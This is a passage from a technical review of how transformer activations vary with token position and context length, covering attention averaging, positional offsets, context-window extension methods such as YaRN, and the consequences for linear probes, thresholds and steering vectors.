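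#### What weakens the effect

Words in a text are not independent. If every pair of values has correlation ρ, the variance of a uniform average becomes

σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

which never falls below ρσ². Even a correlation of 0.01 keeps the standard deviation at about a tenth of σ at position 10,000, where independent tokens would give a hundredth. Whatever the tokens of a text have in common, such as its language or topic, survives the averaging, while details that differ from word to word cancel out. A probe for the topic of a text might therefore lose little at late positions even if a probe that depends on a particular earlier word loses a lot.

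Attention is also selective. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) analyses a mathematical model in which attention may sharpen as the text gets longer. If it sharpens fast enough, only a limited number of tokens close to the query shape the output, but if it sharpens more slowly, the number of relevant tokens grows without limit and the output becomes a local average.

If attention scores stay fixed, a relevant token's share of the attention shrinks as irrelevant tokens accumulate. If its score is 5 higher than the scores of n irrelevant tokens, its share is e⁵/(e⁵ + n), which is 60% when n is 100 but only 1.5% when n is 10,000. If the model instead multiplies its scores by a factor proportional to log n, the lead doubles from 5 at n = 100 to 10 at n = 10,000, where the share is now 69%. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers*,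 show for a simplified model that the critical growth rate for this factor is logarithmic. Slower growth makes all tokens collapse towards one direction, and faster growth stops them from exchanging information. The Qwen models and YaRN, a method for extending a model's context, use logarithmic scaling. Variation in the attention output should therefore fade more slowly in such models, though the paper does not measure this in a trained model.

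#### What layer normalization repaired

Li and colleagues also tested whether normalizing the attention output helps. They trained very small models with one layer, one head, no residual stream and no other normalization. The models had to find the largest item in a set, or look up the value stored under a given key. Neither task depends on the order of the items, so positional encoding played no part. They trained the models on sets of up to 16 items. The table gives accuracy on larger sets, averaged over 100 training runs.

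| Items in the set | Largest item, plain | Largest item, with layer normalization | Lookup, plain | Lookup, with layer normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.3% | 99.4% |
| 1,024 | 78.0% | 81.0% | 67.6% | 71.7% |
| 4,096 | 44.2% | 49.2% | 38.7% | 44.1% |
| 16,384 | 20.8% | 22.6% | 17.8% | 22.4% |

The gains are consistent but small compared with the losses. Layer normalization kept the mean and variance *across the components* of an output vector more stable as the sets grew, but the variance of each component *across inputs* still decreased.

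Both can be true because the output can be written as μ + ε/√N, where μ is the same for every input and ε carries the differences between inputs. As N grows, μ makes up more of the vector. Normalization restores the vector's overall size, but it scales both terms by the same factor, so μ still makes up just as much of the vector. Rescaling would restore all of the lost variation only if μ were zero. The normalization before each step of an ordinary transformer has the same limitation.

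Two other changes helped more. Sharpening attention at test time, which reduces the averaging itself, raised accuracy on the first task at 16,384 items from 20.8% to 27.1%, or to 30.4% with layer normalization. Training on sets of up to 256 items raised accuracy on the lookup task at 16,384 items from 17.8% to 77.8%, or to 82.6% with layer normalization. A model trained on longer inputs can evidently learn to handle much of the shift. The decline in these toy models therefore probably overstates the decline in current language models, which are trained on long texts.

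### Why flat norms can hide a changing distribution

Aparin and Gaintseva measured the norm of the whole residual stream in a late layer, while Li and colleagues measured the variance of one component of one attention output in the first layer. The same model can therefore have both constant norms and vanishing variance.

The residual stream contains the token's own embedding and the outputs of every feed-forward step so far, and neither of these averages over the context directly. *Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (2026) works out the difference under simplifying assumptions. The expected squared length of a feed-forward output is the same at every position, while that of an attention output at position i is

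α + β/i

Uniform averaging gives the same formula, where α is the squared length of the values' shared mean and β/i is the remaining variance around it. The attention output therefore shrinks quickly over the first few tokens and then levels off at a length of √α, while its variance keeps falling.

Suppose that the other parts of an activation have a combined length of 100, and that attention adds a varying part at right angles to them. Let this part be 30 long at position 100 and shrink as N^(−0.5), to 3 at position 10,000. The norm of the activation is then

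√(100² + 30²) = 104.4 at position 100

√(100² + 3²) = 100.04 at position 10,000

Between positions 100 and 10,000, the norm falls by 4%, which would be hard to notice among generated tokens whose norms vary by 12.5%, but the variation that attention contributes falls to a tenth of its earlier size. If a probe reads attention's contribution, its scores would cluster more tightly around their average, and a threshold set at position 100 to catch the highest scores might never be reached at position 10,000. A steering vector of fixed length would still make up about the same fraction of the activation.

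A steady norm also says nothing about direction. The average activation can move from one region to another without getting longer or shorter.

It is not known how much of the first-layer effect reaches the later layers, where most probes and steering vectors operate. Each later layer can amplify small differences in some directions without responding to large ones in others.

### Reconstruction error at different positions

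Sparse autoencoders rebuild activations from a few learned directions, called features. Their error provides indirect evidence about later layers, because if it changes with position, some property of the activations has probably changed too.

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, found that later tokens were harder to reconstruct than earlier ones. They had rescaled every activation to the same norm beforehand, so larger norms cannot explain this. They guessed that later tokens carry more features because more text precedes them. However, their texts were only 64 tokens long, so "later" means within the first few sentences.

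Google DeepMind's Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, used sequences of 1,024 tokens and left out special tokens such as the start-of-text token. In the middle layer of Gemma 2 9B, the error started near zero and rose rapidly over the first few tokens. What happened next depended on the part of the model:

| Activations | Error after the initial rise |
|---|---|
| Attention outputs | Keeps rising, but is essentially flat after about 100 tokens |
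| Feed-forward outputs | Peaks around the tenth token, then declines slightly |
| Residual stream | Keeps rising and levels off more gradually |

Lieberum and colleagues suggest that feed-forward steps mostly do local work, such as recognizing short phrases, while attention becomes more useful as the preceding text grows. A larger error can mean that the activations vary more or that the autoencoder represents them less well, and these curves do not separate the two.

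The flat curve for attention can still be compared with Li and colleagues' result, because these autoencoders read the heads' outputs at the same point in the attention step, before the final matrix multiplication and any normalization of the output. The error did not drop between positions 100 and 1,000, whereas it would have dropped tenfold if the variance fell as 1/N and the autoencoder missed a constant fraction of it. Either the variance in this layer holds steady, or the fraction the autoencoder misses grows almost exactly as fast as the variance shrinks. The first explanation is simpler, and it suggests that selective attention largely offsets the averaging in the middle of a trained model, at least up to 1,000 tokens.

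*AdaptiveK* (2025) also found little change over this range. It describes an autoencoder that uses more features for more complex texts. On Gemma-2-9B, the autoencoder's reconstruction measures differed by less than 5% across positions 10, 100, 200, 500, 800 and 1,000. This is consistent with the earlier finding that later tokens need more features, because the autoencoder adjusts how many it uses.

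Massive activations can also produce a trend with length that has nothing to do with ordinary tokens. Delisle and Tan tested a published autoencoder for Pythia-160M on texts of different lengths:

| Text length in tokens | Share of total variance unexplained | Share unexplained outside the dominant direction |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 2.4% | 19.4% |
| 512 | 6.3% | 18.9% |
| 2,049 | 11.9% | 17.8% |

The autoencoder gets slightly better as texts grow longer when error is measured outside the direction that massive activations dominate. By the usual measure, it seems to get five times worse because longer texts dilute the extreme tokens, which are easy to reconstruct. A study of reconstruction error at late positions therefore has to exclude the extreme tokens or report the error outside that direction.

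### Measurements at tens of thousands of tokens

No published study appears to report how the norms or spread of ordinary tokens' activations change over tens of thousands of positions in a trained language model. The measurements of norms and reconstruction error by position cover about a thousand tokens at most, and the accuracy figures at 16,384 items come from one-layer models.

*Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) applies autoencoders to longer documents, of 24,000 to 32,000 tokens. It compares the concepts that two kinds of autoencoder find in a document, but not how well they reconstruct its early and late tokens.

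Huber, Chang and colleagues (2026) come closest in *Short Data, Long Context*. They repeated a 2,048-token block 64 times, for a total of 131,072 tokens, and ran the sequence through Meta's Llama-4 Scout. They then measured the cosine similarity between the activation of the last token before the end marker in each copy and the corresponding activation in the first copy. Although the text was identical, the activations pointed in different directions, and the differences grew from layer to layer. The differences did not grow steadily with distance, so the activation from a later copy could be more similar to the first copy's than the activation from an earlier copy was.

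The comparison holds content fixed, which cannot be done when comparing early and late passages of natural text. But cosine similarity ignores activation size, and a single repeated block cannot show how activations spread across different texts. Huber and colleagues attribute the differences to the model's positional encoding. However, if later copies could attend to earlier ones, they also had more repeated text to attend to, which may explain part of the change.

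## Positional encodings, average offsets and longer context windows

Activations can have the same norm and spread at every position and still have a different average at each one. To find the average at one layer, run many texts through the model and average the activations at position t over all of them. The result is the m_t of the earlier model of probe scores. Averaging m_t over all positions gives a single vector μ, and the *positional offset* is p_t = m_t − μ. Every activation then has three parts:

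h_t = μ + p_t + c_t

The content part, c_t, differs from text to text and averages to zero across texts at each position. *Exploring Context Window of Large Language Models via Decomposed Positional Vectors* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2024) uses the same split and calls the sum μ + p_t a positional vector.

A linear probe's score becomes

w·h_t + b = (w·μ + b) + w·p_t + w·c_t

The bracket is the same for every token, and w·c_t is the evidence from the text. The term w·p_t shifts every score at position t by the same amount, whatever the text. This changes the false-alarm rate unless w is at right angles to the offset, or the offset is constant over all the positions where the developer sets the threshold and later uses the probe. Suppose the scores of harmless tokens follow a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and the threshold lies 2 above their mean at early positions, so the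 probe flags 2.3% of harmless tokens there. If w·p_t is 0.5 higher at late positions, the probe flags 6.7% of harmless tokens there, and if it is 0.5 lower, 0.6%.

An offset also changes where steering starts. If the steering direction v has length 1, the offset p_t moves the activation by v·p_t along v before steering is applied. This has the same effect along v as adding v·p_t to the steering strength α.

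Measuring offsets takes many texts. If the content part of each activation typically has length 100, an average over 100 texts still contains a random vector of length 10, which is easy to mistake for an offset. Over 32,000 texts, roughly the number Dong and colleagues used, that length falls to about 0.6. Natural texts also tend to begin alike, with titles or introductions, so averaging mixes this shared content into the estimated offset. Random strings avoid that problem but are unlike the text probes are used on.

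### Where position enters a model

Some models, such as GPT-2, learn a separate vector for each position and add it to the token's embedding before the first layer. A position's offset at the input is its vector minus the average of all the position vectors.

Most current open models use *rotary position embedding* (RoPE) instead, which adds nothing to the residual stream. It groups the components of each query and key into pairs and rotates pair i at position t by the angle tθ_i, where

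θ_i = B^(−2i/d_h)

and B, the base, is a large number such as 10,000. If a query pair and a key pair have lengths a and b and an angle φ between them before the rotation, they contribute

a b cos(φ + (t − j) θ_i)

to the attention score between tokens t and j. Only the distance t − j matters, because both vectors rotate at the same rate. The value vectors do not rotate at all.

The pairs turn at very different speeds. Wu, Du and Peng (2026) calculate in *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* that with Llama 3's base of 500,000, the fastest pair completes more than 5,215 turns over 32,768 tokens, while the slowest completes about a hundredth of a turn. Fast pairs distinguish neighbouring tokens, while slow pairs hardly change from one token to the next.

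A third group of models has no positional encoding in some or all layers, an arrangement known as NoPE. These models can still derive position from the *causal mask*, which lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The first token can attend to one token and the hundredth to a hundred, and this difference can affect their activations.

Without a causal mask, rotary encoding seems to put little information about absolute position into the residual stream. *Give it Space! Explicit Disentangling of Positional and Semantic Representations in Encoders* (2026) tests encoders, in which every token attends in both directions. In encoders with absolute position vectors, probes that predicted each token's position from its activation explained 82% to 99% of the variance in position at every layer but the last. The range was 6% to 32% with rotary encoding.

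### How a rotary model acquires offsets

Language models that generate text do have the causal mask. Starting in the first layer, it lets the first token attend only to itself, so a head's average output at that position is the plain average of the value vectors. Dong and colleagues point out that if attention were uniform, every later position would have the same average output, and there would be no offset. But heads give some tokens more weight than others, so the average output can differ between positions.

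If an attention head reads two equally common kinds of token, with values 1 and 0, and gives each token of the first kind e ≈ 2.72 times the weight of one of the second kind, its average output at the first token is 0.5, because that token can attend only to itself. The average rises to 0.62 at the second token, which can attend to two tokens, and to 0.71 by the tenth, and it approaches 0.73 as the text grows. The average output therefore depends on position even though the head uses no positional information, and most of the change happens within the first few tokens.

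In the next layer the first tokens already differ from the rest, and this makes later positions distinguishable too. For example, if a head's attention score for the first token is 5 higher than for every other token, the first token receives 60% of the attention when there are 100 other tokens, but only 13% when there are 1,000. If the first token's value vector is zero, as it nearly is at an attention sink, the head's average output grows from 40% to 87% of the ordinary tokens' average value vector, and this growth becomes part of the offset.

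Rotary position encoding adds to the effect. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) proves that a rotary head spreads its attention unevenly even when every input token is identical. Uneven weights on identical value vectors would not change the head's output, but the first token's value vector differs from the others. The first token's distance from token t is t, or t − 1 if counting starts at one, so even a head that responds only to relative distance gives the first token a weight that depends on t.

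#### Evidence from attention scores

*Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?* measures how much absolute position affects attention scores in texts of 256 tokens. It first predicts each score from the distance between the two tokens, with a free parameter for every distance, then calculates how much more of the variance their absolute positions explain. In Llama-3.2-3B, absolute position explained an additional 29.6% of the variance for the first five query positions, 3.2% for positions 12 to 24 and 0.3% beyond position 200. Switching off the causal mask reduced the additional variance explained, averaged over all heads, from 1.43% to 0.51%.

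The paper attributes the mask's share to the softmax denominator, which has more terms at later positions. But the scores in this test are computed before the softmax, so the denominator in the same layer can't affect them. In layers after the first, the mask must affect the scores through activations that earlier layers have changed, which are the activations a probe reads.

No single direction contains the position signal. In Llama-3.2-1B, the direction that best predicted position accounted for only 3% of the effect on attention scores.

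#### Components that drift with position

The signal is nonetheless visible in individual components of the activations. Yu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigate Position Bias in LLMs via Scaling a Single Hidden States Channel*, averaged activations over 2,000 random strings of length 1,000. They discarded the first 30 tokens, whose values are often extreme, and smoothed the rest over windows of 100 tokens. In every model they examined, some components of the averaged activations rose or fell steadily from the start of the string to the end. They typically found dozens or hundreds of such components, though many fluctuated a lot around the trend. A version of TinyLlama without positional encoding also had them, and Yu and colleagues attribute them mainly to the causal mask.

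The strings were random, so shared openings or late conclusions can't explain the trend. It also extends far beyond the first 25 tokens, where absolute position has most of its effect on attention scores. A slow drift may have little effect on any one attention score and still add up over a thousand positions. If a probe has weight on a drifting component, the probe's score drifts with position too.

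The model itself uses these components. Yu and colleagues had Mistral-7B look up one entry in a list of 50 key–value pairs. It was least accurate when the entry was in the middle. In layers 2 to 8, they stopped the tokens of the correct entry from attending to anything before it, as if the entry came first in the text. Attention to the entry in layers 15 to 20 then rose, and so did accuracy. They had not changed those later layers, so the activations must have carried the difference. This intervention also removes information about the preceding text, but a narrower one had a similar effect. Subtracting a fixed value from component 213 of a pair's activations greatly increased attention to that pair.

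#### Offsets across the whole window

Dong and colleagues studied how offsets spread through the layers. They trained variants of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, with different positional encodings and attention ranges. Each variant was trained on a further 50 billion tokens, in texts of 2,048 tokens. After the first layer, only about the first four tokens had average activations distinct from the rest. By the seventh layer, the averages differed across all positions. Llama-3-8B, Yi-9B and Qwen1.5-7B showed the same first-layer pattern.

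Deleting parts of early tokens' value vectors can show where later tokens get their offsets. Deleting the entire value vectors of the first four tokens barely changed the later tokens' averages in the RoPE model, where their cosine similarity with the originals was 0.84. In the NoPE model, the similarity fell to −0.16. The first few tokens are therefore essential to later offsets when the model has no other source of position, and less so with RoPE.

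In the same paper, deleting only the offset part of those four value vectors raised the rotary model's perplexity from 6.06 to more than 1,000, while deleting the entire vectors raised it only to 11.98. The attention sink probably explains the larger increase, which is therefore better evidence about sinks than about position. A sink's value vector is close to zero, so its offset must nearly cancel the mean of all value vectors. Deleting the offset leaves that mean, and every head that puts most of its attention on the sink then adds a large multiple of it to later tokens.

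### Past the trained window

A model's *context window* is the longest text that it accepts or was trained on. Dong and colleagues ran three models on texts twice as long as their trained windows. The table shows the attention on the initial tokens, averaged over the positions in each range.

| | Llama-3-8B | Yi-9B | TinyLlama-size NoPE model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained window | 8,192 | 4,096 | 2,048 |
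| Perplexity at the trained window | 6.74 | 7.08 | 11.75 |
| Perplexity at twice the window | over 1,000 | 102.58 | 351.49 |
| Attention on initial tokens, inside the window | 0.467 | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| The same, up to 1.5 times the window | 0.1 | 0.344 | 0.02 |
| The same, from 1.5 to 2 times the window | 0.005 | 0.056 | 0.0006 |

Beyond the context window, the sinks disappear and the average activations move away from those inside it. In Llama-3-8B, their similarity to the averages inside the window fell to 0.30. Of the TinyLlama variants, only two, both of which restricted attention to a short range of recent tokens, kept their averages and perplexity stable up to 8,192 tokens.

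These measurements show that the averages and the predictions fail together. To test whether the averages cause the failure, Dong and colleagues replaced them. At the fourth layer of the NoPE model, they subtracted each position's average from tokens after the first four and added one taken from the trained window, stretched to cover the longer text. This is perplexity on books:

| Model and change | 2,048 tokens | 4,096 tokens | 8,192 tokens |
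|---|---|---|---|
| NoPE, unchanged | 11.92 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 |
| NoPE, averages stretched by a factor of 2 | 13.54 | 15.58 | – |
| NoPE, averages stretched by a factor of 5 | 28.15 | 47.65 | 73.79 |
| RoPE, unchanged | 10.17 | over 1,000 | over 1,000 |
| RoPE, dynamic frequency scaling | 10.17 | 10.45 | 28.58 |

Replacing a single vector per position at one layer recovers most of the lost performance at 4,096 tokens, which is strong evidence that unfamiliar averages cause much of the collapse in this model. The replacement recovers only part of the loss at 8,192 tokens, and it makes predictions worse on short texts. Dong and colleagues did not try it on a rotary model, where unfamiliar rotation angles are a second possible cause.

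### Context extension

Developers usually train a model on fairly short texts and then change its positional encoding so that it accepts longer ones, often with some further training. Chen, Wong and colleagues (2023), in *Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation*, show why a rotary model needs the change of encoding. Its attention score is a sum of cosines, which can be small at all distances up to 2,048 tokens and very large beyond that. One curve fitted to random points stayed roughly between −1 and 1 inside the window but exceeded 8,000 outside it. Without a change of encoding, more than 10,000 steps of further training on longer texts extended a LLaMA model's usable window from 2,048 to only 2,560 tokens.

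Their remedy, *position interpolation*, shrinks every position before the rotation. If L is the old window and L′ the new one,

t becomes t · L / L′

When the context window grows from 2,048 to 8,192 tokens, the model rotates position 8,000 by the angles of position 2,000, and all distances stay within the range used in training. Chen and colleagues extended LLaMA models to up to 32,768 tokens with 1,000 steps of further training. The 7-billion-parameter model's perplexity on books at 8,192 tokens fell from over 1,000 to 6.95.

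The formula also applies to short texts. Position 400 now gets the angles of position 100, and neighbouring tokens are only a quarter as far apart as before. Chen and colleagues expected this crowding to hurt performance and found that it did so slightly in some cases. At 2,048 tokens, the same model's perplexity was 7.20 before extension, 7.13 after extension to 8,192 tokens and 7.23 after extension to 32,768.

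#### Treating fast and slow pairs differently

Fast pairs have been through all their angles many times during training, so long distances bring them nothing new, and shrinking them only blurs the order of nearby tokens. Slow pairs that never completed a turn do meet new angles past the window. Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues (2023), in *YaRN*, therefore adjust each pair according to how many turns r it completes within the old window:

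r_i = L θ_i / 2π

θ_i becomes (1 − γ) θ_i / s + γ θ_i, where s = L′ / L

For Llama models, YaRN recommends γ = 0 for pairs that complete less than one turn over the original context window, which applies the full interpolation, and γ = 1 for pairs that complete more than 32, which leaves them unchanged. Between these limits, γ rises linearly with the number of turns. Llama 2 has 64 pairs per head, a base of 10,000 and a window of 4,096 tokens, so 21 pairs keep their original speed, 18 slow down by the full factor s and 25 slow down by less.

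Raising the base B has a similar effect, because it slows the slow pairs most and leaves the fastest at one radian per token. According to *A Survey on LLM Mid-Training* (2025), this is the most common method in large models, combined with further training on 20 to 800 billion tokens, 25% to 30% of them from long texts. Huber and colleagues got the best average results in a small model with a base of 10,000 for training on short texts and 500,000 for the extension. Such an increase also changes rotation over short distances. Over 1,000 tokens, a pair in the middle of the range turns by 10 radians with the lower base and by 1.4 with the higher one.

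#### YaRN's attention temperature

More tokens also spread a head's attention more thinly, as *Extending LLMs' Context Window with 100 Samples* (2024) explains. YaRN counters this with a temperature T, by which it divides every attention score:

score = q·k / (T √d_h), where √(1/T) = 0.1 ln s + 1

Peng and colleagues chose the formula by finding the temperature that gave the lowest perplexity at each of several values of s. YaRN multiplies both the query and the key by √(1/T), so the score is multiplied by the square, 1/T. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (2026) notes that the score's multiplier therefore grows as the square of a logarithm, faster than the purely logarithmic scaling in some other models.

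For a 32-fold extension, the multiplier is 1.81. It is the same at every position, so attention becomes sharper in short texts as well. In the earlier example, where a relevant token scores 5 above each of 100 irrelevant ones, the multiplier raises the lead to 9.1 and the relevant token's share of attention from 60% to 99%, unless further training changes the scores.

Dynamic scaling avoids this by setting s from the length of the current text and not scaling texts that fit in the old window, so the rotary model in the table above keeps its perplexity of 10.17 at 2,048 tokens. But it breaks the rule that a token's activations don't depend on what comes after it. If the model processes a long prompt in a single pass, the prompt's total length determines every token's rotation angles, so token 500 can have different activations in a short prompt and a long one that begin with the same 500 tokens.

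### Carrying a probe or vector across an extension

If a developer fits a probe, its threshold or a steering vector on short texts and then leaves it unchanged, the activations it is later used on will depend on their token positions.

| Where it runs | What may have changed |
|---|---|
| Past the trained window, in a model without extension | Offsets leave their familiar range, sinks disappear and predictions collapse |
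| New positions in an extended model | Offsets come from other parts of the old window, and rotations may change which tokens receive attention |
| Old, short positions in an extended model | The same text gets different angles, sharper attention or different weights |

The first case matters little in practice, because a model with a perplexity over 1,000 is useless even if a probe still works on it. Real deployments involve the other two cases.

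#### New positions

Dong and colleagues found that context extension stretches the averages. When they used dynamic scaling to double the window of the rotary TinyLlama, the stretch factor was 2.05, and each new average had a similarity of 0.99 to the closest old one. For a fourfold extension, the factor was 3.75 and the similarity 0.96. If offsets stretch this way in larger models, w·p_t at the new positions stays within the range it had inside the old window. A threshold set on examples from the whole old window would then account for most of the new offsets, but one set on the first 200 tokens would not, because its examples cover only a small part of that range.

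The similarity figures may overstate the match because they compare μ + p_t rather than p_t alone. If μ is ten times as long as the offset p_t and at right angles to it, reversing the offset still leaves a similarity of 0.98. That reversal would flip the sign of the shift w·p_t in a probe's score without changing its size.

Offsets also capture only the average effect of position. Wu and colleagues analyse how rotation can reverse which of two tokens a head scores higher. A query for a country may score "France" above "chair" at one distance and below it at another, even though neither token has changed. This reversal changes the content part c_t, so correcting the offset would not undo it. They prove that, under certain conditions, as the window grows, a given preference must eventually either reverse too often or become insensitive to a one-position shift. The theorem covers a single head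 with fixed queries and keys, so it doesn't establish how often a probe's input would change.

Rotation alone cannot explain the differences that Huber and colleagues found between repeated copies of a text. Moving a block by 2,048 positions rotates all its queries and keys together, which leaves every attention score within the block unchanged. Apart from rounding errors, the copies can differ only if they are affected by text outside the block, for example by attending to earlier copies, or if another part of the model depends on absolute position. Llama-4 Scout, the model in that test, mixes rotary layers with layers that have no positional encoding. The experiment doesn't show how much of the difference an offset would explain.

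#### Old positions

Probes trained before a model's context window was extended may not work as well afterward, even on short texts. Similar perplexity doesn't rule this out, because a model can predict equally well from different activations.

There appears to be no published test that takes a probe or steering vector built before a context extension and applies it unchanged afterward. Kramár and colleagues compared short and long inputs, not a model before and after extension. The closest evidence comes from other kinds of further training. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to two successors of each: the developer's instruction-tuned model and a *distilled* model, which DeepSeek had trained on reasoning written by a stronger model.

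The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC changed by no more than 0.027 on the main test set, whose safe prompts deliberately contain alarming words. The part of a rotation at right angles to w doesn't affect the score, and the angle poorly predicted the change in accuracy. The threshold was less stable than the AUROC. On a second set of harmless prompts that sound harmful, the probes flagged 29% to 42% on the base models and 38% to 68% on the distilled ones. Shire and Kim's frozen guardrail probes showed the same pattern after model updates.

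Context extension could do less or more damage than distillation or instruction tuning. It can take little training, since Peng and colleagues extended Llama 2's context window sixteenfold in only 400 steps. But some developers train on hundreds of billions of tokens, and extension changes the rotation angles by design, which distillation and instruction tuning need not do.

In *Shifting Mechanisms*, Enouen and Galhotra (2026) probed models before and after their context windows were extended. Other researchers had trained these 665-million-parameter models on 100 billion tokens at a context length of 16,000, then on 5 billion more at 32,000. Each prompt listed 20 objects in 20 boxes. One probe predicted a box's place in the list from its activation, and another predicted the object in the box.

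| Model | Place in list, before extension | Place in list, after | Object, before | Object, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE in every layer | 94.8% | 94.9% | 99.0% | 99.1% |
| RoPE only in layers with short-range attention | 82.7% | 83.9% | 99.4% | 99.5% |

The near-identical accuracies show that a linear probe can still read the information after an extension, but not that a probe fitted before the extension still could. Enouen and Galhotra fitted new probes for each model and standardized its activations separately. Refitting would hide a rotation of the relevant direction, and standardizing would remove any shift in the overall average.

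The models did use the information somewhat differently after the extension. In a third design, with RoPE in every layer but short-range attention in half of them, the ratio of answers based on place in the list to answers based on the objects themselves fell from 0.40 to 0.27. The missing test is to fit a probe and its threshold on one of the 16,000-token models, then run it unchanged on the 32,000-token version with the same short prompts.

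## Why a fixed steering strength acts unequally across positions

Additive steering adds the same vector, αv, to short and long activations alike. The argument that this has unequal effects rests on four premises:

1. Later layers respond to an activation's direction, not its norm.
2. Adding αv turns the activation by an angle that depends on α/r_t, the *relative strength*.
3. The norm r_t differs between positions.
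4. A larger turn changes the text more.

If all four hold, a single α gives some tokens a larger dose than others.

The first premise is almost exactly true in pre-norm models, but the activation's norm still has one effect. Adding a steering vector of length α at right angles to an activation of norm r_t lengthens the activation to √(r_t² + α²), so the outputs of later layers turn it less. For an activation of norm 100, a vector of length 20 adds only 2% to the norm, while a vector of length 100 adds 41% and makes the steering harder for later layers to undo.

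### How far one vector turns different activations

If v has length 1 and is at right angles to the activation, the angle θ of the turn satisfies

tan θ = α / r_t

The table shows the turn and the *concept score* for α = 20. The concept score is the cosine between the activation and v, and it is zero before steering.

| Activation norm | Turn | Concept score after steering |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 21.8° | 0.37 |
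| 100 | 11.3° | 0.20 |
| 5,000 | 0.23° | 0.004 |

If the activation and v start at an angle φ, the formula becomes

tan θ = α sin φ / (r_t + α cos φ)

The same vector can also turn two activations of equal norm by different amounts. At norm 100, it turns an activation by 8.9 degrees if φ is 60 degrees and by 10.9 degrees if φ is 120 degrees.

The third premise clearly holds for attention sinks, whose norms can be dozens of times those of ordinary tokens. A steering vector that works on other tokens changes a sink's activation very little relative to its norm. This probably has little effect on the text, because attention copies almost no information from a sink to other tokens. Scaling the strength up to the sink's norm might do more harm by turning the sink's key away from the queries it normally matches.

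The premise is much weaker for generated tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, their activation norms have a coefficient of variation of 12.5%. If the average norm is 100, the norms one standard deviation below and above it are 87.5 and 112.5, and α = 20 turns these activations by 12.9 and 10.1 degrees. At a norm of 100, the same turns would require α = 22.9 and α = 17.8. Most of this variation seems to come from differences between individual tokens rather than from their position.

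The gap between those two turns is never more than about 7 degrees. It is widest when α is about equal to the average norm, where the turns are 48.8 and 41.6 degrees. When α is much larger than both norms, both turns approach 90 degrees and the gap nearly disappears.

Attention reduces the scatter further. For a small turn, steering token j changes its normalized activation by about √d (α/r_j) v. If the attention weights stay the same, the output of a head at a later token t changes by about

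√d (Σ_j A_tj α/r_j) W_V v

where W_V is the matrix that computes value vectors and the sum runs over the steered tokens. The later token thus receives a weighted average of their relative strengths. If the head attends equally to 100 steered tokens whose norms vary independently by 12.5%, this average varies by only about 1.25%. A steady drift in norms would not average out, but random differences between tokens largely do.

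### The GPT-2-XL experiments of 2023

Turner and colleagues measured the length of a steering vector at each token position in GPT-2-XL and divided it by the norm of the activation it would change. The vector's length can differ between positions because their method subtracts one short prompt's activations from another's at each position.

For "Anger" minus "Calm", the ratio of the steering vector's length to the activation's was zero at the first position. Both prompts begin with the same start-of-text token, so their activations there cancel exactly, and this method never steers that token. At the next two positions, before layer 20, the vector was nearly as long as the activation. Steering worked well with a coefficient of 10, which made the added vector almost ten times as long as the activation. If the two are at right angles, the addition turns the activation by 84 degrees and replaces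 nearly everything the model had computed about those two tokens. The ratio also fell with depth, so the same coefficient adds a relatively shorter vector in later layers.

The experiments steered only the first few tokens of the prompt. Generated tokens received no addition, so the steering could affect them only through attention to the prompt. Adding the vector further along the prompt had a stronger effect, but adding it at the last token reliably broke the syntax. The last token's activation directly determines the next word, and Turner and colleagues suggest that the model cannot integrate the change through attention. Nothing suggests that the last token has an unusual norm.

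Very large coefficients sometimes did no obvious harm. In early trials on GPT-2-XL, the model still produced readable English when the "Anger" minus "Calm" vector was added with a coefficient of 2,000. This is because normalization removes the activation's extra size, leaving only the change in direction. At a coefficient of 10, the activation already points almost entirely along the steering vector, so raising the coefficient to 2,000 turns it by less than 6 degrees more. Later tokens receive only normalized information from the steered ones, so their activations stay at an ordinary size.

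At a coefficient of only 100, however, a vector made from "I talk about weddings constantly" and its negation produced broken text. The number of steered tokens may explain the difference. The wedding sentences are longer, so their vector overwrote most of an eight-word prompt, while the anger vector changes two tokens. Turner and colleagues' test of random vectors supports this explanation. At a coefficient of 10, random vectors spanning as many tokens as the anger vector changed the output noticeably but left it about as coherent, so overwriting two prompt tokens evidently doesn't stop the model from writing sensibly.

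### From the turn to the text

The fourth premise, that a larger turn changes the text more, is the least secure. Taimeskhanov and colleagues show in an idealized model that even equal doses can have unequal effects. Each concept in the model is a separate set of tokens, and each context contains only one concept. The model has no normalization, so activation norms play no part.

Each token z has log-odds M(z), which measure how much likelier it is after texts that express the target concept than after texts that do not. It follows from their definitions that steering changes the probability of z after context c to

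p_α(z | c) ∝ p(z | c) exp(α M(z))

As steering strength increases, the probability of token z rises as long as M(z) is above the average of M over the model's current predictions. Steering also raises that average, so most tokens become more likely up to some strength and then less likely. Tokens outside the target concept peak at lower strengths than those within it, so there is a range of strengths where steering favours the concept without reducing the output to a few words.

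The steering strength α at which a token's probability peaks depends on the context. Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with log-odds of 2, 1 and 0. If their probabilities before steering are 1%, 9% and 90%, the middle token peaks at α = 2.25. If they are 10%, 30% and 60%, it peaks at α = 0.90. The best strength differs by a factor of 2.5 even though no norm has changed, so correcting for norms would not make steering equally effective everywhere.

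Experiments also show that the effect of steering need not be proportional to its strength. *VERS* (Vitenko, 2026) shortens the reasoning of Qwen3 models by steering them away from doubts that begin with words such as "Wait". The method adds a vector only at paragraph breaks and scales it to the norm of the activation there, so its α is a relative strength. On 400 mathematics problems, Qwen3-1.7B used 32.2% fewer tokens at α = 1 and 29.8% fewer at α = 0.5. If the vector is perpendicular to the activation, halving α from 1 to 0.5 reduces the angle by which it turns the activation from 45 to 27 degrees. Ordinary variation in norms would cause a far smaller change, yet most of the saving remained even after this halving.

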